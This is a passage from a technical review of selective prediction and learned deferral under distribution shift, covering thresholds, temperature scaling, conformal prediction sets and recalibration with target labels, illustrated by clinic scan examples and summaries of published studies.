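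None of these measures includes the expert's mistakes. Combined accuracy does, because it is the share of all cases in which the final answer is right, whether the model or the expert gave it. At 80% acceptance in the table, the model makes 104 errors and the radiologist reads the other 200 scans. If she is right on 95% of them, she makes 10 errors, and the combined accuracy is 88.6%. If those scans are so blurred that she is right on only 60%, she makes 80 errors, and the combined accuracy is 81.6%, only 1.6 percentage points above the model's accuracy alone.

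Researchers have to measure the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases at each level of shift, because an average over all source cases can be much too high. Some measures avoid the problem by assuming that the reviewer is always right. Traub and colleagues describe one such measure, which several studies have reported at a review rate of 0.5%. The assumption gives a best-case result and becomes less realistic as images get harder to read. *SwordBench* left out severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. A good rule should defer such an image, but a human expert may do no better with it than the model.

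An average over the target can also hide a group of cases on which the rule does badly. Worst-group error is the error rate in the group where it is highest. In WILDS, one model for classifying land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, so Koh and colleagues judge it by its accuracy on the African images.

In the scan example, the accepted error on blurred scans was 20% both before and after the mix of clear and blurred scans changed. A clinic that had tracked this error on its source data would have been warned before the shift, when its overall accepted error was still 3.4%. This only works if the clinic knows which groups to track and has enough labelled cases in each. With many small groups, one will probably show a high error by chance.

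### Who chose the threshold?

Test results also depend on which data the researchers used to set the threshold. Suppose the clinic in the table wants an accepted error of at most 10%.

If the model keeps its source threshold, it answers 80% of target scans and gets 13.0% of those wrong. The clinic can instead label a sample of n target scans and reset the threshold. If the sample contains unusually few errors, the new threshold might accept 75% of scans, with an error of 12.1%. A researcher who has the labels of all 1,000 test scans can pick the threshold that accepts 65% and report an error of exactly 10.0%.

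These three results should be reported separately because they measure different things. The first shows how much harm the shift does if nobody adjusts the threshold. The second shows how well the rule works after recalibration with a given number of labels, provided that the researchers test it on other scans and report n. The third shows the best that any threshold could do on this test set. A clinic can use either of the first two procedures but not the third, which would require the labels of future scans. The third result is still useful as a bound. Comparing it with the first shows how much harm the misplaced threshold does, and comparing it with the second shows how much is lost by having only a small sample. But if a paper reports only the third, the rule will appear to meet its error limit even if it would often exceed that limit in use.

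A budget threshold needs no labels, but it still depends on the sample. Rabanser and Papernot note that if researchers use m cases to set a threshold that accepts a share c, the actual share typically differs from c by about √(c(1 − c)/m). With a target of 70% and 100 cases, the difference is about 4.6 percentage points.

Some papers report more than one kind of result. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, plotted the trade-off between accuracy and acceptance both with thresholds from a validation set and with thresholds computed on the test set. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of models that identify molecules from mass spectra, reported the area under the error curve and checked on held-out data whether a threshold set for a target error met that target.

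In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how much hindsight can distort a related comparison. Routers send each request to one of several AI models, and researchers usually judge them against the best single model in the pool. One major benchmark picks that model using the evaluation data. Using 393 requests from the HELM Safety benchmark, they compared this practice with picking the model on training data. They defined harm as the share of requests whose answer was rated harmful by either of two AI judges.

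Picking the model in hindsight made its harm look 0.003 to 0.030 lower on a random split of the requests, depending on the number of models in the pool. The distortion was 0.045 to 0.113 on categories of request that were absent from the training data.

Whether the router does better than the best single model depends on how that model is chosen. With all 44 models in the pool and new categories in the test, the router had a harm of 0.082. That is worse than the model chosen in hindsight using the test labels, which had a harm of zero, but better than the model chosen using training data, as a company would have to do, which had a harm of 0.113.

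Hindsight can only favour the single model, so the direction of the distortion was known in advance. Its size is less certain because the requests covered only seven categories and the distortion varied widely among the held-out groups. New categories of request may also involve more than covariate shift.

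## How much do deferral rules degrade in tests?

A deferral rule can partly offset a shift without adjustment. If the new cases are harder and the model's confidence falls on them, the rule defers more, and the error rate on accepted cases may barely rise. Some rules behave this way in published tests, but others still accept nearly every case even when the model is right only half the time.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

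Rabanser and Papernot bounded the gap between a rule and a perfect ranking by the sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those cases | A larger model |
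| Ranking error | The accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases | Ensembles, or a second model that predicts the classifier's errors |
| Sampling error | Chance variation in a test of n cases, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n | A larger validation set |
| Residual error | Incomplete training and distribution shift | Training that is robust to shift, or adaptation to target data |

The sum is only an upper bound, so a clinic can't subtract the first four terms from its gap and attribute the rest to the shift. The paper's formula for approximation error doesn't match its description, and the table follows the description. For a scan that is certainly clear and that the model labels "clear", the formula gives the largest possible error, 1.

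Rabanser and Papernot then tested three kinds of shift. The first used two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label. They trained a classifier on the original points and tested it on points they had sheared, rotated by 30 degrees, or moved to the right and down. The second test used CIFAR-10-C at three severities, and the third used the Camelyon17 slides from a new hospital. They report the results as graphs, averaged over five training runs. The accuracy on accepted cases fell further below the perfect ranking's as the shifts became stronger.

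They conclude that deferral no longer isolates the easy cases under shift. The graphs don't fully support this, because some of the wider gap may come from lower accuracy rather than a worse ranking.

The two-moons test also isn't covariate shift in the strict sense, because it changes the label probabilities at some coordinates as well as the mix of inputs. Each point keeps its label when it moves, so one crescent ends up crossing the place where the other used to be.

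The paper's clearest numbers on harder cases come from a test without shift, in which Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The excess area was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter, and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, which the researchers identified from the agreement between people and language models. A random ranking would have an excess area between 0.31 and 0.37 at any accuracy from 20% to 60%. If the model's accuracy on the noisiest questions was in that range, its confidence was of little use for predicting which answers were right. The overall figure would therefore be a poor guide for an operator whose users started asking more of these questions.

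### Why temperature scaling left the gap open

Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a model, divides the model's raw class scores (logits) by a single constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence on every input, and a T below 1 raises it.

Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, with a small convolutional network and two larger ones. It lowered the expected calibration error of all three but left the excess area largely unchanged.

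With two labels, it can't change the ranking at all. If d is the difference between the two logits, the model's confidence is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T))

Confidence increases with d at any value of T, so changing T doesn't change which cases a rule with a fixed deferral budget defers.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence. Suppose one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of T = 1, the model's confidence is 0.576 on the first image and 0.512 on the second. At T = 3, it is 0.411 on the first and 0.428 on the second, so the second now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps require finely matched logits and are rare, although they cite earlier studies that found small improvements in ranking.

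An ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging their predictions reorders the cases. The researchers also trained a small second network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, this network did considerably better than the confidence score of either the ordinary or the temperature-scaled classifier, so the features contained information about errors that the confidence score lacked. On CIFAR-10, there was little room for improvement.

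None of these calibration tests involved a shift. The argument about two-label classifiers still applies to any target distribution, because it doesn't depend on which cases arrive. A better temperature can fix a rule that defers below a fixed confidence, but it can't identify which of a two-label classifier's confident answers are wrong.

### Learned and uncertainty-based deferral for glaucoma

A rejector that learns its ranking from source data may learn patterns that hold only in that data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested whether measures of the classifier's own uncertainty are more robust. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and held out a tenth of the photographs for testing.

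They compared seven methods, all built on the same type of image network. Two were learned. The one-stage method added a "defer" output to the classifier, and the two-stage method trained a small network on the outputs of an ensemble. The other five used an uncertainty score and a threshold. The simplest score measured how close the model's probability was to 0.5. The rest measured how much ten predictions for the same image varied, and they obtained those predictions in different ways:

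- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks
- SWAG, which samples networks from a distribution fitted to the weights during training
- a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights
- dropout, which switches off random units for each prediction.

The researchers judged each rule by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on glaucoma images and on healthy ones, counting only the images it accepted. A model that labelled every eye healthy would be right 97% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Before any deferral, the ensemble was right on 49.4% of glaucoma images and 97.6% of healthy ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.5%.

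Even without a shift, the learned rules' balanced accuracy rose at first, then fell once they deferred more than about 15% of images (one-stage) or 40% (two-stage). The two-stage rule had learned to defer mostly glaucoma images, whether or not the classifier would have labelled them correctly. With three of the uncertainty scores, including SWAG and the Bayesian network, accuracy improved as deferral rose, but with dropout it fell.

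Wundram and Baumgartner then corrupted the test images with five levels of noise and five levels of blur. They found similar deferral behaviour at every level, so the test does not show a rule failing gradually as severity rises. Blur had little effect on most methods. Under noise, the two-stage rule's accuracy fell as it deferred more, so it was deferring correctly classified images and keeping misclassified ones. The one-stage rule became harder to control because lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made it defer less.

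Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved with deferral under noise. The Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place, which would make the rule hard to tune in a clinic.

The researchers also tested classifiers on photographs from a camera not used for the original dataset. None was acceptably accurate, so the researchers didn't test deferral on these photographs. At best, a rejector could have sent most of those patients to a doctor.

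The study used one dataset and two learned methods, as Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge. Three further points weaken the case against learned deferral:

- Both learned methods assumed a fixed cost for deferring and used no record of an expert's answers. The classifier's own confidence is already enough when the expert is equally accurate on every case, so this design removed the main reason to learn a rejector.
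- Uncertainty scores were not reliable as a group, since dropout failed without any shift and only two of the five still worked under noise.
- The test set held only about 300 glaucoma images. If a rule had deferred 80% of them, its accuracy on glaucoma would rest on about 60 images, with a standard error of roughly six percentage points.

### Conformal sets under growing shift

Some conformal rules answer only when the prediction set holds one label. Such a rule can respond to a shift only if its sets change size, which depends heavily on the score used to build them.

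Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, added random noise to every feature of seven tabular datasets, with a standard deviation of up to twice the feature's own. They set the conformal thresholds on clean data, where the prediction sets contained the true label about 90% of the time.

When the noise was as large as the features' standard deviation, the classifier's accuracy fell to 50.2%. With the standard score, one minus the label's probability, set coverage fell to 55.0%. The average set still held only 1.09 labels, so set size was almost no help in detecting these drops.

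The researchers used their own classifier, a tree of fuzzy rules, in both cases. When an input lies outside the range of the training data, the tree assigns less belief to specific labels and leaves more uncommitted. Under noise, a conformal score that used this uncommitted belief produced sets averaging 4.10 labels instead of 1.35. Set coverage was 77.3% instead of 55.0%, still below the 90% target.

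They also ran a milder test on ten datasets. They trained on cases from the lower half of one feature's range, tested on cases from the upper half, and hid that feature from the classifier. Set coverage was 69.7% with their score and 66.7% with the standard one.

The paper describes both tests as covariate shift, but both can change the probability of a label given the features. Adding noise changes a case's features but not its label. In the second test, the hidden feature may affect the label, so the same remaining features can come with different label probabilities in the upper half.

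In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, models from 2021 to 2023 that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. They set thresholds for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then applied the same thresholds to ImageNet-C images corrupted by Gaussian noise, JPEG compression or motion blur.

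The main score for a label is the total probability of all labels at least as likely as that one. The resulting set includes labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches the threshold, so the set is larger when the model spreads its probability over many labels.

| Model | Set coverage at severity 1 | Set coverage at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
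| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

These figures average over the three corruptions. Noise lowered coverage the most, to 53% for SigLIP at severity 5. At that severity, the sets grew to an average of between 146 and 271 of the 1,000 possible labels, depending on the model, but this was not enough to maintain coverage. With the standard score, coverage under strong corruption fell to between 15% and 32%.

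### Failures hidden by a good average

Sharma and Dutta also tested the models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings with about 50 images for each of the same 1,000 classes. Overall set coverage was about 86% for each model, four points below the target. But 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. If the true coverage were 90% for every class, almost no class would fall below 70% by chance in samples of this size.

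Results on the source data, which were ordinary photographs, poorly predicted which classes would fail on sketches. A class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage on sketches. The move to sketches changed which groups were hard, unlike the shift in the example of clear and blurred scans.

The largest version of CLIP classified 61% of sketches correctly, compared with 48% for the smallest, but the share of classes with coverage below 70% hardly changed.

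The same thing can happen after a system has deferred its least familiar cases. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated systems on one collection of skin images and tested them on others. With the medical model BiomedCLIP and an existing conformal method, the sets of possible diagnoses for accepted cases contained the true diagnosis 96.4% of the time overall, but only 77.0% of the time for actinic keratosis, a skin lesion caused by sun damage. In one case, the system accepted an image of this lesion and returned two wrong diagnoses.

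Akhtar and Tanveer raised coverage for that lesion to 97.0% by giving vulnerable classes their own, more generous thresholds. They used validation data to pick the vulnerable classes, and protected any class with too few validation cases by default. This may be practical for a short list of skin diagnoses, but Sharma and Dutta's weak correlations suggest that picking the right classes is much harder when there are 1,000 of them. The method can only add labels to a set, so some of the extra coverage comes from making answers less specific.

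### Does deferral rise enough?

Rabanser and Papernot compared rules across a range of deferral rates, as did Wundram and Baumgartner. These comparisons don't directly measure how much the rules degrade, because they show how well each rule chooses cases to defer but not how many it would defer if the threshold stayed the same.

The conformal tests allow a rough answer because they kept the source threshold. If an operator wants an error rate of at most 10% on accepted inputs, the lowest possible deferral rate, given a perfect ranking, is 1 − (overall accuracy / 0.9). The table compares that minimum with the single-label conformal rule.

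| | Noisy tabular data, standard score | ImageNet-Sketch, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all cases | 50% | 48% to 66% |
| Smallest deferral rate that could meet the limit | 44% | 26% to 46% |
| Deferral rate of the single-label rule | At most 9% | 59% to 82% |
| Accepted error | 40% to 50% | 11% or less |

The figures for tabular data assume that no set was empty, so an average size of 1.09 means that at most 9% of the sets held more than one label. Where the accepted error falls within its range depends on how many of the misses were in those larger sets. The rule deferred far too little at either end of the range.

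On sketches, the single-label rule kept the accepted error near or below the limit, but sent most of the images to the expert. For an operator with few reviewers, this could be as serious a failure as a high error rate. Accepting sets of up to five labels let SigLIP keep 74% of the images. The true label was in 90% of those sets, but the model's top label was right for only 77% of these images. A system that acted on the top label would have had an accepted error of 23%, while a perfect ranking at the same acceptance rate would have had about 10%.

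Sharma and Dutta found that the conformal method set a cautious threshold, but the size of its prediction sets separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones only about as well as the model's ordinary confidence did.

The deferral rate can also rise by about the right amount, as it did in the video question-answering test described earlier, though that test was small and the shift was mild.

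In all these cases, the inputs looked different, so the model's confidence could change in response. A change in how common a disease is gives the model no such signal. Suppose an eye clinic moves Wundram and Baumgartner's ensemble from general screening, where 3% of patients have glaucoma, to a referral service, where 10% do. If the images of patients with and without glaucoma look the same as before, this is label shift. The ensemble's error rate before deferral rises from 3.8% to 7.2%, but balanced accuracy, the study's main measure, stays at 73.5% and so would not reveal the change.

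As in the pneumonia outbreak described earlier, the same image is also more likely to come from a patient with the disease. If an image means a 20% probability of glaucoma in the screening clinic, it means 47% in the referral service. A model calibrated for screening still assigns "healthy" a confidence of 80%, because the image is the same. A rule that answers whenever confidence is above 75% would therefore still label these patients healthy, and would be wrong for nearly half of them.

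## What can recalibration on target samples repair?

To recalibrate, the clinic collects cases from its new mix of patients, usually with labels, and uses them to reset the threshold, the probabilities or the rejector. The classifier still gives every scan the same label, so its error rate before deferral doesn't improve. Recalibration can only change which of these labels the clinic acts on, and some methods can change this more freely than others.

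| Method | What it changes | What it needs from the target | Can it reorder cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The point where the rule cuts the ranking | Inputs alone for a deferral budget, labels for an error limit | No |
| Temperature scaling | Every probability, through one constant | Labels | Only with three or more labels |
| Binning or isotonic regression | The probability at each level of confidence | Labels at every level of confidence | Binning can swap whole bins, isotonic regression can only create ties |
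| One threshold per group | The threshold within each group | The group of every case, and labels in every group | Yes, between groups |
| Refitted rejector | The score itself | Labels, plus the expert's answers if her accuracy varies | Yes |

### Resetting the threshold and the probabilities

A new threshold fully repairs the rejector if the threshold was the only fault, as in the earlier example with ten kinds of scan. A clinic with a fixed deferral cost can keep its threshold, but it needs probabilities that are correct for the target data.

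Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one constant T, is the simplest way to correct them. The probability of label y becomes

p_T(y | x) = exp(z_y / T) ÷ Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Here z_y is the logit for label y, and the sum runs over all labels k. The clinic picks the T that minimizes the average of −log p_T(true label | x) over its labelled cases. In *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019) described this fit as a balance between cases the model gets right, which pull T towards zero and so raise the model's confidence, and cases it gets wrong, which pull T up. They argued that temperature scaling can handle covariate shift if the labelled cases come from the target, but warned that even a small share of wrong labels can distort the result.

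Suppose the model sorts scans into two classes and is right on 95% of them, but 5% of the clinic's labels are wrong at random. The model will appear to be right on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of scans. A temperature fitted to these labels will make the model's confidence too low, so a clinic with a fixed deferral cost will defer too many scans.

One constant also can't correct a model that is overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others. Binning corrects each level separately. The clinic sorts its labelled target cases into bins by confidence, then replaces the confidence in each bin with the model's accuracy there. With isotonic regression, the new confidence also changes in steps as the old one increases, but the method sets the positions of the steps from the data and never reverses the order of two confidences.

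For example, suppose the model is right on 60 of 100 cases with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, and on 55 of 100 cases with confidence between 0.7 and 0.8. Binning assigns the two groups 0.60 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Isotonic regression merges the groups and assigns 0.575 to both. Merging is the more cautious choice because a difference of five cases in a hundred could easily be chance.

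### Why rescaling a score leaves the error curve unchanged

Let s(x) be the model's confidence on input x, and suppose recalibration replaces it with g(s(x)), where g is any strictly increasing function. Temperature scaling is an example when there are two labels. A rule with threshold t on the original score answers x when s(x) ≥ t. Because g is strictly increasing, this happens exactly when g(s(x)) ≥ g(t), so a threshold of g(t) on the recalibrated score accepts the same cases.

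Conversely, if a threshold on the new score accepts a case, it also accepts every case with a higher old confidence, so the accepted cases are again everything above some point in the old ranking. Thresholding either score can therefore produce the same accepted sets. For any target distribution, the acceptance rate and the accepted error depend only on which cases the rule accepts, so both scores have the same curve of accepted error against acceptance rate.

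If the clinic rescales its probabilities but keeps its threshold at 0.9, it moves to a different point on that curve. This can help if the old point was far from the one the clinic wanted. But if no point on the curve meets the clinic's requirements, no rescaling will help. This is consistent with Rabanser and Papernot's finding that temperature scaling barely narrowed the gap to a perfect ranking.

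Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, so all cases on the same step get the same value. A threshold can no longer separate those cases, so the curve loses some points and gains none.

The proof also assumes that the classifier's predicted labels stay the same. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, note that temperature scaling preserves them. Vector scaling and matrix scaling, which apply a linear transformation to the logits, can change the predicted labels and therefore the classifier's accuracy.

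### Two exceptions

The proof requires the new confidence to be a function of the old one. Temperature scaling breaks this requirement when there are three or more labels, because the new confidence also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the other labels. This is why the two images in the previous section's example swapped places.

The other exception is a rule that compares the model with an expert. It ranks cases by the expert's probability of being right minus the model's, so rescaling only one of these probabilities can change the ranking.

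Suppose the radiologist has time for one more scan. On scan A, the model's confidence is 0.95 and she would be right with probability 0.93. On scan B, the model's confidence is 0.70 and her probability is 0.72. She should read scan B, where she has an advantage of 0.02. The clinic then labels some target scans and finds that the model is overconfident. Recalibration lowers its confidence to 0.85 on A and 0.65 on B. The model still ranks A above B, but the radiologist's advantage is now 0.08 on A and 0.07 on B, so she should read A. If she were equally accurate on every scan, recalibration that preserved the model's ranking couldn't change which scan she should read, because her advantage would always be largest where the model's confidence was lowest.

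For this comparison, the clinic needs target scans with both the true label and the radiologist's answer. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* studies how well two learned deferral methods estimate the probability that each of several experts is right. A clinic with few such records might have to use a single error rate for the radiologist. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) combines an expert error rate and a review cost with per-class conformal thresholds to find where deferral breaks even.

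### Repairing the clear-and-blurred example

In the clear-and-blurred example, the model had a confidence of 0.966 on every high-confidence scan. After half the scans became blurred, it was right on only 90.3% of the high-confidence ones. These scans all have the same score, so a confidence threshold has to accept or defer them together. Accepting the low-confidence scans as well would raise the error further. No confidence threshold can therefore bring the error on accepted scans below 9.7%, unless the clinic defers everything.

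Recalibration still helps if the clinic has set a deferral cost. A temperature of 1.5 lowers the group's confidence from 0.966 to 0.903. The fitted temperature may differ, because the same value also has to suit the low-confidence scans, but anything above 1.14 brings the group below 0.95. With a deferral cost of 0.05 errors, the clinic will then defer the whole group, as it should if it can't detect blur. The table compares this with a rejector that can detect blur, for 10,000 scans under the new mix.

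| Rule | Scans answered | Wrong answers | Accepted error | Errors plus 0.05 per deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 7,000 | 680 | 9.7% | 830 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0 | 0 | None accepted | 500 |
| Rejector that detects blur | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% | 380 |

Recalibrating confidence removes most of the avoidable harm, but only by deferring every scan. The rejector that detects blur lets the model answer the high-confidence clear scans, which are 40% of the total and on which its error rate is 2%. If the clinic had an error limit of 5% instead of a deferral cost, a rule based on confidence alone would still have to defer everything. A rule that also used blur could answer about 55% of scans: all 5,000 clear ones and about 465 of the high-confidence blurred ones.

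A separate temperature for each group would also work, even with only two labels. A temperature of 0.86 raises the confidence on clear scans from 0.966 to 0.98, and a temperature of 2.4 lowers the confidence on blurred scans from 0.966 to 0.80. These values match the model's accuracy on each group, and a threshold between them can separate the two groups.

This repair requires someone to think of measuring blur. Earlier work looked for useful groups automatically. Gong and colleagues clustered labelled images from several domains by their features, fitted one temperature per cluster, and gave each new image the temperature of the nearest cluster. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature per domain, then trained a linear regression to predict the right temperature from an image's features.

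Yu and colleagues tested this on microscope images of cells from WILDS. With one temperature for all domains, the expected calibration error of a ResNet-50 classifier averaged 9.8% on the domains used for calibration and 13.8% on new ones. With predicted temperatures, these averages fell to 2.9% and 5.3%. The benefit depended on the model and the data. For a vision transformer on unseen ImageNet-C corruptions, the error fell only from 4.0% to 3.9%. These figures measure calibration, so they don't show how much deferral would have improved.

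### One threshold per language

In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) tested group thresholds on text in African languages. They trained two lightweight classifiers, one to sort news articles in 16 languages into seven topics and one to sort tweets in 12 languages into three sentiment classes. Both used the single-label conformal rule from the first section, with a set-coverage target of 90%.

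Vangala and Navya first set a single threshold using cases pooled from all languages, then a separate threshold for each language. They averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. Applying the pooled threshold to Somali alone changes the mix of cases, as when the clinic went from mostly clear scans to mostly blurred ones.

The pooled threshold gave 90.2% set coverage on news overall, but only 77.5% on Somali and 83.7% on Tigrinya. On tweets, seven of the 12 languages were more than two points below the target. The calibration data contained more cases from other languages, on which the model was also more confident, so the pooled threshold was too permissive for the hardest languages. Separate thresholds brought every language to between 89% and 91%. The change for Somali news was large:

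| | Pooled threshold | Somali threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Set coverage | 77.5% | About 90% |
| Deferral rate | 9.5% | 42.9% |
| Accepted error | 20.5% | 5.6% |
| Wrong automatic labels, as a share of all articles | About 19% | About 3% |

Fewer of the classifier's mistakes on Somali articles go uncorrected because people now read over four times as many of those articles. The classifier itself is no better at Somali than before. Across all 16 languages, the deferral rate on news rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%, so an organization that planned its staffing from the overall figure would have too few Somali readers. On tweets, the overall deferral rate fell from 59.4% to 58.4%, because the separate thresholds moved review effort between languages.

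In their abstract, Vangala and Navya describe the guarantee as a limit on errors among the labels the system assigns automatically. They derive a weaker guarantee, that at most 10% of all incoming texts receive a wrong automatic label. The Somali threshold met both limits by a wide enough margin that a less strict threshold might have met them too.

The distinction matters more where the system defers most texts. With a threshold specific to Amharic, the system deferred 84.7% of Amharic tweets and the model answered the other 15.3%. The guarantee would still hold if about 65% of those answers were wrong. An operator who cares about accepted error has to measure it separately in each language.

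Vangala and Navya also tested the sentiment classifier on two languages absent from its training data, Oromo and Tigrinya. With the pooled threshold, the system labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets automatically. It was right on 33.8% and 37.6% of these, about the same as random guessing among three classes. Separate thresholds restored the 90% set coverage but deferred 96.8% and 95.0% of the tweets. Recalibration can stop a model from answering in a language it can't handle, but the model would need training data to be useful in that language.

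The calibration cases also have to come from the same distribution as the test cases. When Vangala and Navya calibrated on the official development split of the tweets and tested on the official test split, overall set coverage fell to 87.9%. Even with a separate threshold for each language, coverage was 79.8% for Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% for both Algerian Arabic and Nigerian Pidgin. When they mixed the two splits and divided them at random, coverage returned to 90% for all three languages. The splits therefore differed within each language, which a single threshold per language couldn't correct. In use, the method also has to identify the language of each text, which is less reliable for languages with little data.

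### Refitting the rejector

A refitted rejector can learn patterns that nobody has defined as groups. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, do this with regression. They record the fixed classifier's loss on each labelled case (for example, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one) and train a second model to predict that loss from the input. The system defers when the predicted loss exceeds the penalty for deferring. They also tried training a separate classifier and using its probabilities to calculate the first classifier's expected loss.

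The flexible approach can do worse than deferring every case. In one test on CIFAR-10, Vasilyev and colleagues gave each deferral a penalty of 0.2 and added these penalties to the classifier's loss on the images it answered. Deferring every image would have given an average of 0.20, but for a ResNet classifier the regression rejector scored 0.25. The alternative scored 0.13 when the probabilities came from a stronger network.

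Vasilyev and colleagues implemented Platt scaling as a temperature correction, and it made the estimated losses less accurate in their tests. For a weaker classifier, the average absolute error of the best estimates rose from 0.28 to 1.71. They suggest that the method corrects averages over groups of cases but can distort estimates for individual cases. They trained and tested on the same distribution, so these results don't show how either kind of rejector performs after a shift.

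An earlier experiment, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020), did involve a shift. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, trained to answer questions from a dataset called SQuAD. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. When BERT's confidence was 0.6, it was right on about 80% of the SQuAD questions but only about 45% of the others. A threshold on confidence therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions, as the clinic's rule accepted too many blurred scans.

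Kamath and colleagues trained a small model, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its training questions came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that did not appear in the test. They compared the share of questions that each system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80%:

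| System | Acceptance rate at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's confidence | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% |
| BERT retrained with the third dataset, using its confidence | 51.8% |
| Perfect ranking of the original BERT's answers | 74.9% |

The calibrator raised the acceptance rate by about eight points. Training it only on SQuAD questions still gave more than five of those points, so most of the gain must have come from the extra inputs. Removing passage length lowered the acceptance rate from 56.1% to 51.7%. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so it probably helped the calibrator tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, as a measure of blur would help the clinic.

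The advantage almost disappeared when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones. BERT's confidence ranked its answers well enough within either kind of data, but not when the two were mixed. The choice of the third dataset also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, were useful substitutes for each other, but none of the datasets helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require multi-step reasoning.

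Kamath and colleagues then retrained BERT on labelled questions from the unfamiliar dataset in the test. Using the retrained model's confidence gave an area under the error curve of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for the calibrator (lower is better). An operator with target labels may therefore gain more by retraining the classifier, if that is feasible, than by refitting the rejector. Retraining can correct wrong answers that a rejector can only withhold.

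### When the rejector is unsure

A refitted rejector can still choose wrongly between the model and the expert, and a single decision to answer or defer doesn't show how uncertain that choice is. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) uses conformal prediction to show this uncertainty. The rejector outputs a set of options or an interval instead of a single decision. If the set contains both "answer" and "defer", the rejector can't reliably choose between the model and the expert.

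Fang and Nalisnick use the sets for two forms of selective prediction and report safer decisions on tasks that include image and hate speech classification. Their earlier workshop version tested abstention and consensus prediction on CIFAR-10. In the clinic, abstention could mean sending an uncertain scan to a senior radiologist. Consensus could mean that the model and the radiologist both read the scan and the clinic acts only if they agree. Either use takes more staff time than an ordinary deferral.

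After a shift, the clinic would have to set the conformal threshold on target cases with the radiologist's answers, because the method relies on exchangeability, as all conformal sets do. The sets also don't show why the rejector is uncertain. The model and the radiologist may be about equally accurate on a scan, in which case a wrong choice matters little. Or the rejector may have been trained on too few scans of that kind, and one reader may be much more accurate than the other. The set contains both options in either case, so the clinic can't tell from it alone which scans most need a second reading.

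## How many target labels does recalibration need?

The number of labels a clinic needs depends on what it wants to reset. A threshold is a single number, and 100 or 200 labelled target cases can set it reasonably well, unless the threshold has to limit a rare kind of error. Correcting the model's probabilities at every level of confidence takes more labels. Recalibrating a rejector that compares the model with a radiologist also requires the radiologist's answers.

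### How much one threshold depends on luck

Suppose the clinic uses the single-label conformal rule and labels n scans drawn at random from its new patient mix. For a set coverage of 90%, the clinic sets q to the k-th smallest calibration score, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. A different sample of n scans would have given a different q, and so a different coverage on future patients.

To find out how much the coverage varies, replace each score with its percentile, meaning the share of all target scans that have a lower score. If no two scores tie, the percentile of a randomly chosen scan is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future scan's prediction set contains the true label when that label's score is at most q, so the coverage equals the percentile of q. This is the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For it to equal u, one number must fall at u, k −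 1 must fall below it and n − k above it. The probability density at u is therefore proportional to

u^(k−1) · (1 − u)^(n−k)

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its standard deviation is

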